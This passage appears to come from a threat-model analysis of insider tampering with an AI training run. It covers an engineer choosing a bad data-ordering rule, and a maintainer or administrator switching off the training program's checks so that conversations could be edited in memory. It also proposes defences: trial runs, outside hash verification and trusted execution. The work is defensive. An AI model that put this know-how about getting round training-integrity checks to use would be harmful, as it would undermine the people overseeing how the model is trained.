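The remaining risks from an engineer acting alone are therefore some delay and a reviewer accepting a bad ordering rule. The company can reduce the second risk by requiring a trial run for any rule other than a plain shuffle and comparing the run's refund score with those from random orders.

The risk is much greater if a maintainer of the training program helps the engineer, because that program checks the conversations, their order and the counts, and writes the log. If the maintainer switched off those checks, the engineer could even edit conversations in memory. A machine administrator could do the same without the engineer. The company could have someone outside both teams verify the training program's hash at launch, preferably with a trusted execution environment, so that the evidence doesn't depend on trusting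 the administrator.

None of these controls limits the data team, which selects the data before the engineer's loader runs. Once the loader checks are in place, the company's further review time would be better spent on the filters.
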